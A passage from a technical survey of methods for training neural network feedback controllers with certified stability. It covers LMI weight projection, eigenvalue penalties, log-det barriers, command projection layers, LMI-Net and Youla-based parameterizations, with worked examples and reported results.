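which is linear in R and N. The gains follow from K = NR⁻¹. In the example, the gains (10, 0) satisfy this inequality if R has 30 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the gains (0, 10) satisfy it with the two numbers exchanged. The average of the two pairs (R, N) must also be a solution. It corresponds to gains of 5/15.5, or about 0.32 each, which do stabilize the loop but are nowhere near (5, 5). A straight line in the new variables is therefore a curve in the weights, and two controllers that are close in one description may be far apart in the other.

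### The change of variables for a controller with memory

The pendulum controller of Junnarkar and colleagues has memory, so P covers the states of both plant and controller, and multiplying by P⁻¹ no longer removes all the products of unknowns. In 1997, Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali found a substitution that removes them for linear controllers. Junnarkar and colleagues adapt it to the RINN, which has nine weight matrices, K₁ to K₉.

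They divide P into block rows (Z, U) and (Uᵀ, ∗), and P⁻¹ into (R, V) and (Vᵀ, ∗), where the stars stand for blocks that the method does not use by name. From these they form a matrix Y with block rows (R, I) and (Vᵀ, 0). Multiplying a matrix inequality by Yᵀ on the left and by Y on the right does not affect whether it holds, as long as Y is invertible. For a plant x' = Aₚx + Bₚu with measurement y = Cₚx, the term PA becomes YᵀPAY, with block rows

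(AₚR + BₚN₂₁, Aₚ + BₚN₂₂Cₚ) and (N₁₁, ZAₚ + N₁₂Cₚ).

Every block is linear in the new unknowns, which absorb all the products:

- N₂₂ = K₉ and N₂₁ = K₇Vᵀ + K₉CₚR;
- N₁₂ = UK₃ + ZBₚK₉ and N₁₁ = ZAₚR + (UK₁ + ZBₚK₇)Vᵀ + N₁₂CₚR;
- N₃ = UK₂ + ZBₚK₈ and N₄ = Λ(K₄Vᵀ + K₆CₚR);
- ΛK₅ and ΛK₆, which replace K₅ and K₆.

K₈, R, Z and Λ complete the list.

The dissipativity condition also contains squares of the weights, because it is quadratic in the output e and the inputs v of the nonlinear parts, both of which depend on the weights. A Schur complement removes these squares if they have the right sign, which requires two assumptions. In the supply rate, the block of X that multiplies e on both sides must be negative semidefinite, as it is for an L2 gain and for passivity. In the plant's uncertainty, the block of M that multiplies v on both sides must be positive semidefinite. Gain bounds and the sector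 [0, 1] satisfy the second assumption, but a sector [α, β] with two positive slopes does not, because its block is a negative multiple of αβ.

Theorem 4 of Junnarkar and colleagues also assumes that the controller has as many memory states as the plant, and that P and Λ are strictly positive definite. Under these conditions, a controller and a quadratic storage function that satisfy Lemma 2 exist if and only if the LMI in the new variables has a solution with R, Z, Λ and the matrix with block rows (R, I) and (I, Z) all positive definite. To recover the controller, one factors I − RZ as VUᵀ, computes P, and solves linear equations for K₁ to K₉.

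The equivalence holds when the supply rate and the multiplier on the plant's uncertainty are fixed. Most of that multiplier has to stay fixed because letting it vary would create new products of unknowns. The part of the supply rate that multiplies the disturbance can vary, so a designer can also use the same LMI to minimize the gain bound.

The substitution makes it harder to prescribe the controller's structure, because N₁₁ mixes the plant with four of the weight matrices. A requirement on K₁ alone, such as preventing certain memory states from interacting, has no simple form in the new variables. A layered network still keeps its layers, because a zero in K₅ stays a zero in ΛK₅.

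### One round of training

Training usually starts from a linear controller that already has a certificate. Each round of the algorithm then has up to five steps.

1. *Reward step.* The reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO, updates the weights. Call the result θ'.
2. *Certificate check.* For fixed θ', Lemma 2 is an LMI in P and Λ. If the solver finds a solution, the algorithm keeps θ' unchanged, stores the new P and Λ, and goes on to the next round.
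3. *Projection in the new variables.* If the check fails, the algorithm converts θ' into the new variables, using the P and Λ from the last round. An SDP finds the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. Let δ be the distance to it.
4. *Relaxed second projection.* At the nearest point, I − RZ may be almost singular, and P then becomes badly conditioned, so that rounding errors can spoil it. A second SDP accepts any point within a distance βδ and, among these, maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (R, I) and (I, Z). A factor β of 1.1 allows a distance 10% above the minimum.
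5. *Final projection of the weights.* The algorithm takes only P and Λ from this solution. A third SDP finds the weights closest to θ' among all those that this P and Λ certify.

The fifth step is needed because the certified controller from step 4 is close to θ' only in the new variables. Its weights can still be far from θ', as the example with the two plants shows. The last SDP always has a solution, because the controller from step 4 satisfies its constraints.

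An earlier method skips the fifth step and trains the new variables directly, so the gradient of the reward passes through the computation that recovers the weights. Junnarkar and colleagues compared the two methods and found that direct training varied more between random seeds and had more sudden drops in reward. They attribute the difference to projecting in the new variables rather than in the weights.

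Solving the SDPs takes most of the computation. If the plant has nₚ states and the network has n activation functions, and both numbers are much larger than the numbers of inputs and outputs, the operations for each projection grow as (nₚ + n)⁶. Those for the certificate check grow as (nₚ² + n)²(nₚ + n)², and training needs a projection only when the check fails. For a plant with two states, going from 16 to 64 neurons multiplies the leading term of a projection by about 2,400 and that of the check by about 155. All of this computation happens during training, since the finished controller runs without solving any SDP.

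### Projection of a single weight

Suppose training of the loop x' = x − c tanh(x) starts at c = 2, and the specification is still a certificate on |x| ≤ 1. Setting p = 1, the matrix Q is negative definite when λ > 0 and

(1 − α)²λ² − (2c(1 + α) − 4)λ + c² < 0.

Some λ satisfies both conditions exactly when c > 1/α, where 1/α is about 1.313. Analyzing the loop directly gives the same threshold, since the command at x = 1 exceeds the plant's growth only if c tanh(1) > 1.

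A reward step to c = 1.5 passes the check, so the algorithm keeps it. A step to c = 0.9 fails, and the loop would be unstable even near zero, where x' is about 0.1x. A step to c = 1.2 also fails. The loop would still return to zero from any |x| below 0.79, but the specification covers the whole interval up to 1. After either failure, projection returns c to 1.313, the edge of the certified set.

Exactly on the edge, Q is only semidefinite, with λ at about 5.51, and x = 1 has become an equilibrium. Making V fall strictly requires a slightly stronger condition, such as V' ≤ −0.2V, which moves the edge to 1.1/0.762, or 1.444.

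The fixed multiplier in step 5 can also shift the result. The smallest weight that satisfies the condition is 1.477 with λ fixed at 2 and 1.348 with λ fixed at 10. One round may therefore leave c somewhat above the true edge, and later rounds can bring it closer as λ changes.

A reward for low effort tends to keep the weight at the edge of the certified set. Starting from x = 1 and running for one unit of time, the integral of u² is about 1.57 for c = 2, 1.00 for c = 1.313 and 0.56 for c = 0.9. Each reward step therefore moves c below the edge, and the projection moves it back. In a network with many weights, projection cancels mainly the part of the step that leads out of the certified set, so the weights can still move along the boundary to better controllers. They settle in the interior only at a point that would also be a local optimum without the constraint. A controller on the boundary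 has little or no margin for perturbations that the certificate does not cover.

The strength of this pull depends on the length of the runs. At c = 1.313 the state stays at 1, and the total effort grows by 1 in every unit of time. At c = 2 the state returns to zero, and the total effort never exceeds about 2.07. Over a run of five units, for example, the controller with c = 2 uses much less effort, so a reward for low effort would move c away from the edge. Runs in published experiments are often short, and may end before a controller that lets the plant fail is penalized for it.

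### The first projected controllers

Early methods that guaranteed stability for recurrent controllers had non-convex stability conditions, so they allowed only small updates inside a box around the previous weights. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the box with a convex set of stabilizing weights and projects the weights onto this set after every policy gradient step in reinforcement learning.

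Gu and colleagues use networks that have a memory but no implicit equation, so K₅ = 0. They first rescale the activation functions to lie in the sector [−1, 1], which simplifies the quadratic constraint. In discrete time, the stability condition can then be written so that the weights appear linearly, but it contains both P and its inverse, Q₁. They keep Q₁ as the unknown and replace P with 2P̄ − P̄Q₁P̄, where P̄ is the matrix from the previous round. For single numbers, this replaces the curve 1/q with its tangent at the previous value of q. The tangent lies below the curve, so the new condition is stricter, and the convex set contains only some of the stabilizing weights. The tangent and curve agree at the previous value, so the last projected controller satisfies the next round's condition. Therefore, if the first projection has a solution, all later ones do too.

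They tested the method on six plants:

- an inverted pendulum, once with linear equations and once with the sine;
- a pole on a cart;
- a pendubot, which is a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint;
- the lateral position of a car in its lane;
- the frequency of the 39-bus New England power grid, a standard test network, with a decentralized pattern of communication between the controllers.

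In the first five tasks, the controller had 16 tanh neurons and 16 memory states, and it measured positions and angles but not velocities. For the cart, the pendubot and the car, the certificate also required a decay of 2% per step, up to a constant factor. Each round used 6,000 steps of simulated data, and training took tens of minutes on a 36-core machine.

Projected training reached high rewards after the first few projections in every task. Gu and colleagues report that it converged to optimal performance in a single step for the cart, the car and the grid. Plain policy gradient with the same kind of network ended at lower rewards for the cart, the pendubot and the grid, and needed more steps for the pendulums and the car. The controllers it trained let the state diverge from some starting points in every task except the car, which is stable without control.

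This is strong evidence that the projection works, but it does not show that it makes learning itself more efficient. Projected training uses the plant's equations, and its first P comes from a standard LMI design for that plant, whereas policy gradient starts with neither. When one projection is enough for optimal performance, most of the improvement must come from the model. Five of the six plants are linear, so the sector bound for a nonlinear plant matters only for the second pendulum.

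The following year, *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the tangent with the change of variables and allowed a nonzero K₅. For linear plants, its convex condition is equivalent to the original one, so the projection can reach every controller that the sector bounds certify, not only those near the last P. The paper also applied the method to a plant modelled by a neural network. This is the method that trains the new variables directly. The 2024 algorithm, with its final projection of the weights, extended the guarantee from stability to dissipativity.

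### A pendulum rewarded for doing nothing

In the pendulum experiment of Junnarkar and colleagues, the reward conflicts with the constraint. A run lasts 201 steps of 0.01 seconds, and the reward at each step is −u²/200, which does not depend on the angle. If the pendulum exceeds its angle or velocity limit, the run ends and the remaining steps count as zero, the highest possible reward, so the controller is not penalized for letting the pendulum fall.

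They trained a RINN with 16 activation functions and two memory states under the stability constraint, and compared it with a linear controller trained with the same algorithm and constraint. They also compared it with two networks trained without a constraint, a RINN and an ordinary network with two layers of 19 neurons. They trained each of the four types three times, with different seeds.

The unconstrained networks learned to output zero, which kept their cost close to zero but let the pendulum fall. The constrained RINN started at about the same cost as the linear controller and finished at about a tenth of that, close to the cost of the unconstrained networks. In a simulated run from an angle of 1 radian, it used less torque than the linear controller but took longer to bring the pendulum upright. One would expect this of a controller that training has pushed towards the edge of the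 certified set, though Junnarkar and colleagues do not report how close the final weights are to that edge.

They then varied three settings, again with three seeds each. The costs below are fractions of the largest possible cost, averaged over the last tenth of training. The conditioning parameter t multiplies the identity blocks in the matrix with rows (R, I) and (I, Z). A larger t keeps I − RZ further from singular but excludes more controllers.

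| Setting | Value | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 32 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Rounds per projection | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Conditioning parameter t | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The rows for 16 activation functions, for projection in every round and for t = 1.5 all describe the standard settings, yet their means range from 0.02 to 0.05, so differences of that size are noise. The three large values are too far from the rest to be explained this way. Projecting only every 20 rounds means solving fewer SDPs, but the weights can drift far from the certified set in the meantime, and the correction then probably undoes much of what the reward steps achieved. More troublingly, the network with 32 neurons did much worse than the one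 with 8, although in principle it can do everything the smaller network can, since the extra weights may be zero. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. This suggests that the computation required for the SDPs is not the only obstacle to larger networks.

### Training on one model and certifying on another

The reward step needs only a simulator, which can differ from the design model used in the constraint. In the experiment with the metal rod on a cart, the simulated rod bends, while the LMI uses the rigid design model with its uncertainty block. The constraint limits the L2 gain from a disturbance d in the motor force to the cart's position and velocity, e. Junnarkar and colleagues state the limit as 0.99, but their supply rate is proportional to 0.99|d|² − |e|², which gives a limit of √0.99, or about 0.995.

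The reward at each step is exp(−|x|²) + exp(−u²), where x is the state of the flexible rod and u is the controller's output, so the maximum over a 2,000-step run is 4,000. The two unconstrained networks scored highest but did not stabilize the cart. A controller that always outputs zero gets 2,000 from the second term alone, however the cart moves. The constrained RINN scored close to the unconstrained RINN and well above the linear controller with the same guarantee. When the cart started 1 metre off centre, the constrained RINN brought it back in about the same time as the linear controller and with less force.

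A version that only penalizes constraint violations reached about a quarter of this reward, although it had performed about as well as the projected version on the pendulum. The guarantee from projection holds for the continuous-time design model. It does not automatically carry over to a simulation with finite time steps or to a digital controller, and the solver's numerical errors need a separate check.

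### Guaranteed stability margins

Control engineers often express robustness as a margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the command can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how far the command's phase can shift before that happens, for example because of a small delay. The United States Federal Aviation Administration includes such margins in its rules for aircraft. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase change slightly at the same time.

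The disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the command by a complex number (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2) and requires stability for every δ with |δ| < a. For a = 0.353, this includes all gains between 0.70 and 1.43 (3 decibels in either direction), all phase shifts up to 20 degrees, and many combinations of the two. In the loop x' = x − c tanh(x), a constant gain of 0.70 alone raises the smallest weight with a certificate on |x| ≤ 1 from 1.313 to about 1.88.

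In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) build this requirement into the projection. A complex factor makes sense only for linear systems, so they replace δ with a block at the plant's input that may be nonlinear or time-varying and has L2 gain at most a. The block satisfies an integral quadratic constraint with a diagonal multiplier, and the sign assumption of Theorem 4 holds. The change of variables then removes all products except those with this multiplier. The multiplier stays fixed during a projection, and each successful certificate check updates it. One can find the largest disk margin of a finished controller by bisection on a, repeating the check at each value.

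They trained a RINN with 16 activation functions on the flexible rod with a = 0.353 and the same reward as before. It scored about 2,250, against about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same margin and about 3,000 for the two unconstrained networks. The linear controller scored less than the 2,000 that a zero command earns, so this reward heavily penalizes stabilizing the cart. Comparing the two certified controllers is fairer, and adding neurons raises the score there by about 50%. The LMI is built for the rigid rod and has no separate block for the bending, so the margin is proven only for the rigid model.

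### Larger networks

All these controllers have at most a few dozen neurons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, met the same limit with observers, networks that estimate a plant's state and the disturbances on it from measurements. The matrix in their stability condition grows with every neuron and layer, and they describe training under the full condition from the start as slow and numerically unstable. They therefore train first on the plain Lyapunov inequality at sampled points, which requires no SDP, and add the matrix condition only for final fine-tuning. The first stage proves the inequality only in a small neighbourhood of each sample, but it often leaves the weights close to the certified set, so the second stage has less to correct.

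Sampling can also replace the LMI in the projection. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) treats the decrease of a Lyapunov function as a direct constraint on the weights. The aim is for every controller produced during training to stabilize the plant on a certified region. The Berkeley dissertation *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* presents the alternation of reward steps and SDPs, then a procedure that trains on counterexamples. The verifier in this second procedure splits the state space into smaller pieces and handles the activation functions without sector bounds, which removes one source of conservatism. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) makes the projection a layer of the network, so the reward's gradient accounts for the correction.

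## Other ways to impose the constraint: penalties, projection layers and built-in parameterizations

Weight projection requires solving semidefinite programs throughout training, and the computation needed for each one grows steeply with the number of neurons. The alternatives put the constraint in the training loss, in a layer that corrects the network's output, or in the formula that turns trainable parameters into a controller. Some of them provide a proof of stability for every controller that training produces, while others provide one only for a finished controller that passes a check.

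### Penalizing the largest eigenvalue

A symmetric matrix E satisfies E ≤ 0 exactly when its largest eigenvalue, λmax(E), is not positive. Junnarkar and colleagues use this fact in a second training method, which needs no SDP. They write the dissipativity condition as E ≤ 0 and add the term

λₛ max{0, λmax(E)}

to the loss that PPO minimizes. The term is zero if the certificate holds and grows with the violation. PPO adjusts P and the multipliers together with the network's weights. Writing P as P̃ᵀP̃, with P̃ free, keeps it positive semidefinite.

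The penalty factor λₛ must be large enough to outweigh the reward. In the loop x' = x − c tanh(x), a certificate on |x| ≤ 1 requires c to be at least 1.313, but a reward for low effort pushes c down. For runs of one unit of time from x = 1, lowering c slightly from 1.313 reduces the integral of u² by about 1.03 times the change in c. Suppose the penalty is k times the shortfall of c below 1.313, with the shortfall serving as a simple stand-in for the eigenvalue. With k = 2, training stops at c = 1.313. With k = 0.5, the reduction in effort outweighs the penalty, and c falls to about 0.33, where the loop is unstable.

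An engineer seldom knows this threshold in advance. For the pendulum, Junnarkar and colleagues tried factors of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and kept 0.1, the smallest for which the final controller satisfied the condition. The cost was comparable to that of the projected RINN, and the later stages of training were steadier. For the flexible rod, the smallest factor that gave certified controllers with all three seeds was 1. These controllers earned only about a quarter of the projected version's reward because their weights had hardly changed from those of the initial linear controller. Smaller factors gave higher reward but failed the check.

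If the final check succeeds, the proof is as strong as after projection, because both methods use the same inequality. Until then there is no guarantee, and a run may end without one.

### Barriers

Unlike a penalty, a barrier acts before the constraint is violated. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, write the constraint as M > 0 and add −ρ log det M to the loss, where ρ is a small positive number. As the weights approach the edge of the permitted set, det M tends to zero and the added term tends to infinity. This keeps the controller a small distance inside the edge, and the distance shrinks with ρ. For the tanh loop, with a barrier of −ρ log(c − 1.313), training would settle with c about 0.1 above the edge for ρ = 0.1 and about 0.01 above it for ρ = 0.01.

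Training moves in discrete steps, so an update can still jump over the barrier. Pauli and colleagues test each update with a Cholesky factorization, which writes M as a triangular matrix times its transpose and succeeds only if M is positive definite. The test adds no computation because they use the same factors to compute the inverse of M, which is the gradient of log det M. They keep the updates inside the set by using small steps that shrink as training goes on. Searching for the largest admissible step would also work but takes more computation. Unlike an SDP, the barrier method allows products of unknowns, so the multipliers can change together with the weights.

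In tests that imposed an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, training a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons took 1.15 times as long with the barrier method as without a constraint. Projecting after every step took 7.35 times as long, and ADMM, which alternates between gradient steps and SDPs, took 79 times as long. The barrier and projection methods reached about the same accuracy, 90%.

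These networks were classifiers, and two of their advantages may not carry over to controllers. The matrix for a Lipschitz bound is quick to factorize because its nonzero blocks all lie on or next to the diagonal. In a closed loop, P can connect every state of the plant and controller to every other, so much of this structure may be lost. The barrier also needs a starting point inside the permitted set. Sufficiently small weights provide one for a Lipschitz bound, but a controller with small weights leaves an unstable plant unstable. A certified linear controller could be the starting point instead, as it is for the projected RINN.

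ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, take LMI-constrained training to much larger networks, again classifiers. Their first method, Lip-Loop, rescales the activation functions so that the condition becomes convex, and solves an SDP in each round. The cost of the SDP grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so they add a second method, RS-LMI, which gives each layer its own condition, τI − WᵀW ≥ 0. The square root of τ then bounds the layer's gain, and the product of these bounds covers the whole network. To save computation, RS-LMI imposes the condition only on a few random directions and penalizes violations there.

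RS-LMI trained the 18-layer network ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 1,533 seconds with 5.4 gigabytes of memory. LipDiff, which penalizes the eigenvalues of the full condition, took 29,648 seconds and used 117 gigabytes.

ul Abdeen and colleagues claim the bound only "with high probability", and even that looks optimistic. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs amplifies one direction tenfold and leaves the length of all perpendicular vectors unchanged. A random ten-dimensional subspace captures about 1% of the squared length of the amplified direction, so the largest gain found there is about 1.4. Computing the largest singular value of each finished weight matrix would settle the matter at little cost. The reported bound for ResNet18 is also about 65,000, far too large for most feedback loops. The method shows that LMI-like penalties can run at this scale,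 but it does not provide a usable certificate for a controller.

### Correcting the command

A projection layer corrects the network's output rather than constraining its weights. Donti, Roderick and colleagues introduced an influential version for controllers in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2021). They first solve an SDP for a linear feedback law and a Lyapunov function V that proves the law stabilizes every plant in an uncertain family. A neural network then outputs a command, and the layer replaces it with the nearest one that makes V decrease fast enough for every plant in the family. Such a command always exists because the linear feedback law provides one. The layer is differentiable, so training can account for its corrections.

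For the plant x' = x + u with V = x², the condition V' ≤ −0.2V requires a command toward zero of magnitude at least 1.1|x|. A network with u = −1.2 tanh(x) meets this requirement at x = 0.5, where its command is −0.555. At x = 1 its command is only −0.914, so a projection layer changes it to −1.1. Projecting the weight instead would raise it from 1.2 to 1.444 to meet the requirement at x = 1, which would change the command at every nonzero state. The layer changes the command only where it is too weak, and it works for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

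However, the projection becomes part of the controller and has to run at every control step. It needs the current state, or a reliable estimate of it, and a motor strong enough to carry out the corrected command. If the command's magnitude is limited to 2, no admissible command exists for |x| > 1.82. A poorly chosen V can also rule out good commands, and training the network does not change V.

### LMI-Net

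Tang and colleagues apply the projection to the unknowns of an LMI. Their network receives the matrices of a plant and returns a linear controller with its certificate, so an engineer with thousands of similar plants need not solve an SDP for each. In the joint design task, the plant is x' = Ax + Bu + Ed with a disturbance of size at most 1. With R = P⁻¹ and N = KR, the substitution that made Lyapunov's condition linear in the weights, the requirement is that the matrix with block rows

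(AR + RAᵀ + BN + NᵀBᵀ + 0.1R, E) and (Eᵀ, −0.1I)

be negative semidefinite and R be at least 0.001I. The feedback u = NR⁻¹x then keeps the state inside the ellipsoid xᵀR⁻¹x ≤ 1 despite the disturbance.

Both conditions fit the general form F(y) ≥ 0, where y contains the entries of R and N. Projecting directly onto this set is hard, so LMI-Net introduces an additional matrix X and splits the condition in two:

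- X = F(y), which describes an affine set, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line or plane;
- X ≥ 0, which describes the cone of positive semidefinite matrices.

Projecting onto either set alone is simple. For the affine set, the layer solves a system of linear equations. For the cone, it computes the eigenvalues of X and replaces the negative ones with zero. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Replacing the −1 with zero gives the matrix whose entries are all 1.5, which is the nearest positive semidefinite matrix.

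The layer combines the two projections through Douglas–Rachford splitting. Starting from a point z = (y, X), each iteration has three steps:

1. Project z onto the affine set, with an additional pull towards the network's original output. Call the result w.
2. Reflect z across w, which gives 2w − z, and clip its negative eigenvalues. Call the result v.
3. Replace z with z + v − w.

If the LMI has a solution, w converges to a point in both sets. Training needs the derivative of this result with respect to the network's output, and differentiating through thousands of iterations would be expensive. At the limit, however, another iteration changes nothing. Writing an iteration as z = Φ(z, ŷ), with ŷ the network's output, and differentiating both sides gives

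(I − ∂Φ/∂z) ∂z/∂ŷ = ∂Φ/∂ŷ.

Solving one linear system therefore replaces backpropagating through all the iterations. LMI-Net forms this system at the last iterate because the exact limit is unavailable, so the gradient is also approximate.

Tang and colleagues trained LMI-Net and a network without the layer on random plants with two states. Both had two layers of 64 neurons and used the same loss, which included a penalty on constraint violations. The test plants were harder than the training plants because each had one unstable direction and the growth and decay rates could be up to 50% larger.

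| Method | LMI violated | Loop unstable | Time per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 79.2% | 56.7% | 0.006 ms |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 14.6% | 0.6% | 0.331 ms |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 iterations | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.661 ms |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 3.4% | 0.0% | 2.628 ms |
| SDP solver | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.067 ms |

On plants like those in training, the penalty alone left 3.2% of the loops unstable. Penalizing violations on training examples therefore gives little assurance of stability on new plants, and the layer accounts for most of the improvement. A loop can be stable without satisfying the LMI, which also requires the ellipsoid to hold under disturbances. For 3.4% of the test plants, LMI-Net returned a stabilizing controller without a valid certificate.

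These violations don't contradict the convergence theorem, which concerns the limit. After any finite number of iterations, the output lies in the affine set but may still be slightly outside the cone. For example, suppose the only requirement is c ≥ 1.313 and the network outputs 1.2. With σ = 0.1, one of the paper's values for the pull towards the original output, successive iterations return 1.200, 1.257, 1.308, 1.332, 1.333, 1.323, 1.314 and 1.310. The fourth to seventh values satisfy the requirement and the eighth does not, even though the sequence converges to 1.313. More iterations usually help, but no fixed number guarantees that the constraint holds for all inputs.

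One simple remedy is to project onto F(y) ≥ εI for a small positive ε. If this stricter condition has a solution, the iterates satisfy the original condition after a finite but variable number of steps. Another is to check the eigenvalues of F(y) at the end and call an SDP solver if the check fails. At the rates in the table, 4,000 iterations plus a solver call for 3.4% of the plants would take about 2.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.1 milliseconds for solving every SDP.

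### Weights that need no constraint

Lyapunov's condition AᵀP + PA < 0 tests a given matrix A. Run backwards, it produces stable matrices. Choose positive definite matrices P and W and a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S, and set

A = P⁻¹(S − W/2).

Then AᵀP + PA = −W, so x' = Ax is stable for every allowed choice of P, W and S. Every stable A also has this form. For example, the mass and spring correspond to the P found earlier, W = I, and S with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Writing P and W as XᵀX + εI, each with its own free matrix X, and S as Y − Yᵀ with a free matrix Y removes the remaining conditions. A training algorithm can then change the free matrices in any way and the system will remain stable.

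The same idea works for neurons. A RINN with one neuron has a unique output if K₅ < 1. Setting K₅ = 1 − W/(2Λ) with W and Λ positive guarantees this and can produce every value below 1. Revay, Wang and Manchester extended this approach to recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which have the same form as the RINN but run in discrete time. Any values of a REN's free parameters give a contracting network, meaning that two copies that receive the same inputs but start from different internal states converge to each other exponentially fast. A variant also keeps the Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit.

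This construction requires every entry of the matrix to be freely chosen, but in a closed loop the plant fixes some of them. In the mass-and-spring example, the row (0, 1) means that velocity is the rate of change of position, and no controller can change that. A stable network can also destabilize a plant. The Youla parameterization, from the 1970s, solves this problem by changing the network's input.

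Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine it with RENs in *React to Surprises*. Their controller has three parts: a base controller that already stabilizes the plant, an observer that predicts the next measurement, and a stable network that receives the difference between the measurement and the prediction. They call this difference a surprise. The network adds its output to the base controller's command.

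The doubling plant shows why this works. With a disturbance d, the state x moves to 2x + u + d. The base controller u = −1.5x stabilizes the plant, and the observer predicts 2x + u, so the surprise is d. If the network adds a command q, the state moves to 0.5x + q + d. Since the prediction includes q, the network cannot influence its own future inputs, so there is no feedback loop through it. The state stays bounded if q stays bounded.

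Let q be g times the latest surprise. The loop is then stable for every g. At g = −0.5, the network cancels what remains of the last disturbance, and the controller behaves like u = −2x. At g = 1,000, disturbances of size 1 can drive the state to about 2,000, so a stable controller can still perform badly. If the network received the state instead, with q = gx, the loop would be stable only for −1.5 < g < 0.5. Barbara and colleagues call this second arrangement residual reinforcement learning. One can certify its stability by limiting the network's gain, but the limit is usually conservative.

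The argument relies on an accurate prediction. If the true plant changes to 2.1x + u + d, the surprise becomes 0.1x + d. Because the surprise now depends on the state, it closes a feedback loop through the network, and the system is stable only for −10 < g < 4. With model error, the network needs a bounded gain as well as stability, so a REN with a Lipschitz limit is useful.

For linear plants, the Youla parameterization covers all stabilizing linear controllers. For nonlinear plants, many earlier versions only guarantee stability around a known equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues argue that learned controllers need a closed loop that is contracting and Lipschitz, because they will meet operating conditions that were absent from training. Their parameterization achieves this if the plant is linear or fully measured. If the plant is nonlinear and only partly measured, unknown disturbances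 can destroy the property. The loop's response to known inputs, such as reference signals, is still contracting and Lipschitz, and its response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

In exchange, training becomes ordinary gradient descent, with no SDP and no check after each step. Even random weights give a stable loop under the method's assumptions. The numerical examples include short training runs and rewards with no stabilizing effect, the two conditions under which the unconstrained networks let the pendulum fall. The projected RINN, by contrast, needs no base controller, because solving its LMI can produce one.

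If the plant is already stable, the base controller can be zero. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) describes earlier work in which the controller contains a copy of the plant's dynamics and a freely trainable stable network. For fully measured plants, this form covers exactly the controllers that preserve stability. According to the paper, nonlinear Youla parameterizations had not been widely used on real systems. Older versions contained an operator inverse, which made them hard to optimize.

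### A built-in control law with learned conditions

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, fix only the form of the controller. They consider plants x' = f(x) + g(x)u and look for a storage function V and a supply rate

s(x, u) = xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu,

where small neural networks compute V, Q, S and R from the state. The dissipativity condition is V' ≤ s(x, u) for every command u. If R is positive definite, the command that minimizes the supply is u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx, and the supply is then −xᵀ(SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q)x. If the matrix in brackets is positive definite, V falls everywhere except at zero, so this command stabilizes the plant.

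An example is the system x' = x + u with V = x²/2, Q = 1, S = 0.5 and R = 0.2. The supply rate is x² + xu + 0.2u², which is at least V' = x² + xu. The formula gives u = −2.5x, which makes the supply rate −0.25x². This controller also minimizes the integral of 0.2u² + 0.25x² over all time. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the controller is always optimal for some cost. Since training determines that cost, they add a loss term that pushes it towards the cost the engineer wants.

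The formula stabilizes the plant only if V, Q, S and R satisfy the conditions, and training enforces these with eigenvalue penalties at sampled states. Checking dissipativity directly would also require sampling commands, so Wang and colleagues rewrite the condition as a matrix inequality that depends only on x. A gradient search looks for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. The guarantee holds only after dReal, a program that decides whether formulas with real numbers can be true, has searched the whole region and found no violations.

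They compared the total cost, summing x² + u² over runs from 30 random starting states. For a pendulum whose controller had no memory, the dissipativity method's cost was 37.8, against 119.7 for a standard method that learns a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Much of this gap arises because the standard method does not optimize cost. On a linear circuit, a network trained only for cost achieved 15.0, below the theoretical optimum of 19.5, but failed to stabilize the circuit. The optimum is a minimum over stabilizing controllers and infinite time, so a lower cost can only reflect the finite length of the runs. The dissipativity method matched the optimum. All the networks had at most 32 neurons per function, and for a flexible rod on a cart the verified region extended only 0.1 from zero in each of the four states.

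### Choosing a method

If a stabilizing controller and an accurate model already exist, the Youla parameterization is the natural first choice because its guarantee holds however training goes. Without a base controller, weight projection has the best evidence for small networks. A barrier could make larger networks practical, but its speed was measured on classifiers. A penalty is easy to add to existing code and worth trying if a failed run would do little harm. Each proof in the table holds for the model used to derive it.

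| Method | When a proof exists | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight projection | After every projection | A design model for which the LMI has a solution | SDPs throughout training |
| Eigenvalue penalty | After a successful final check | A penalty factor found by trial | Repeated training runs |
| Barrier | After every update that passes the Cholesky test | Certified starting weights | Small steps and a factorization per update |
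| Command projection | At every control step with an admissible command | A Lyapunov function, the state and a strong enough motor | A projection at every control step |
| LMI-Net | After a successful check of each output | An LMI with a solution for each plant | Thousands of iterations per plant, and a solver for failures |
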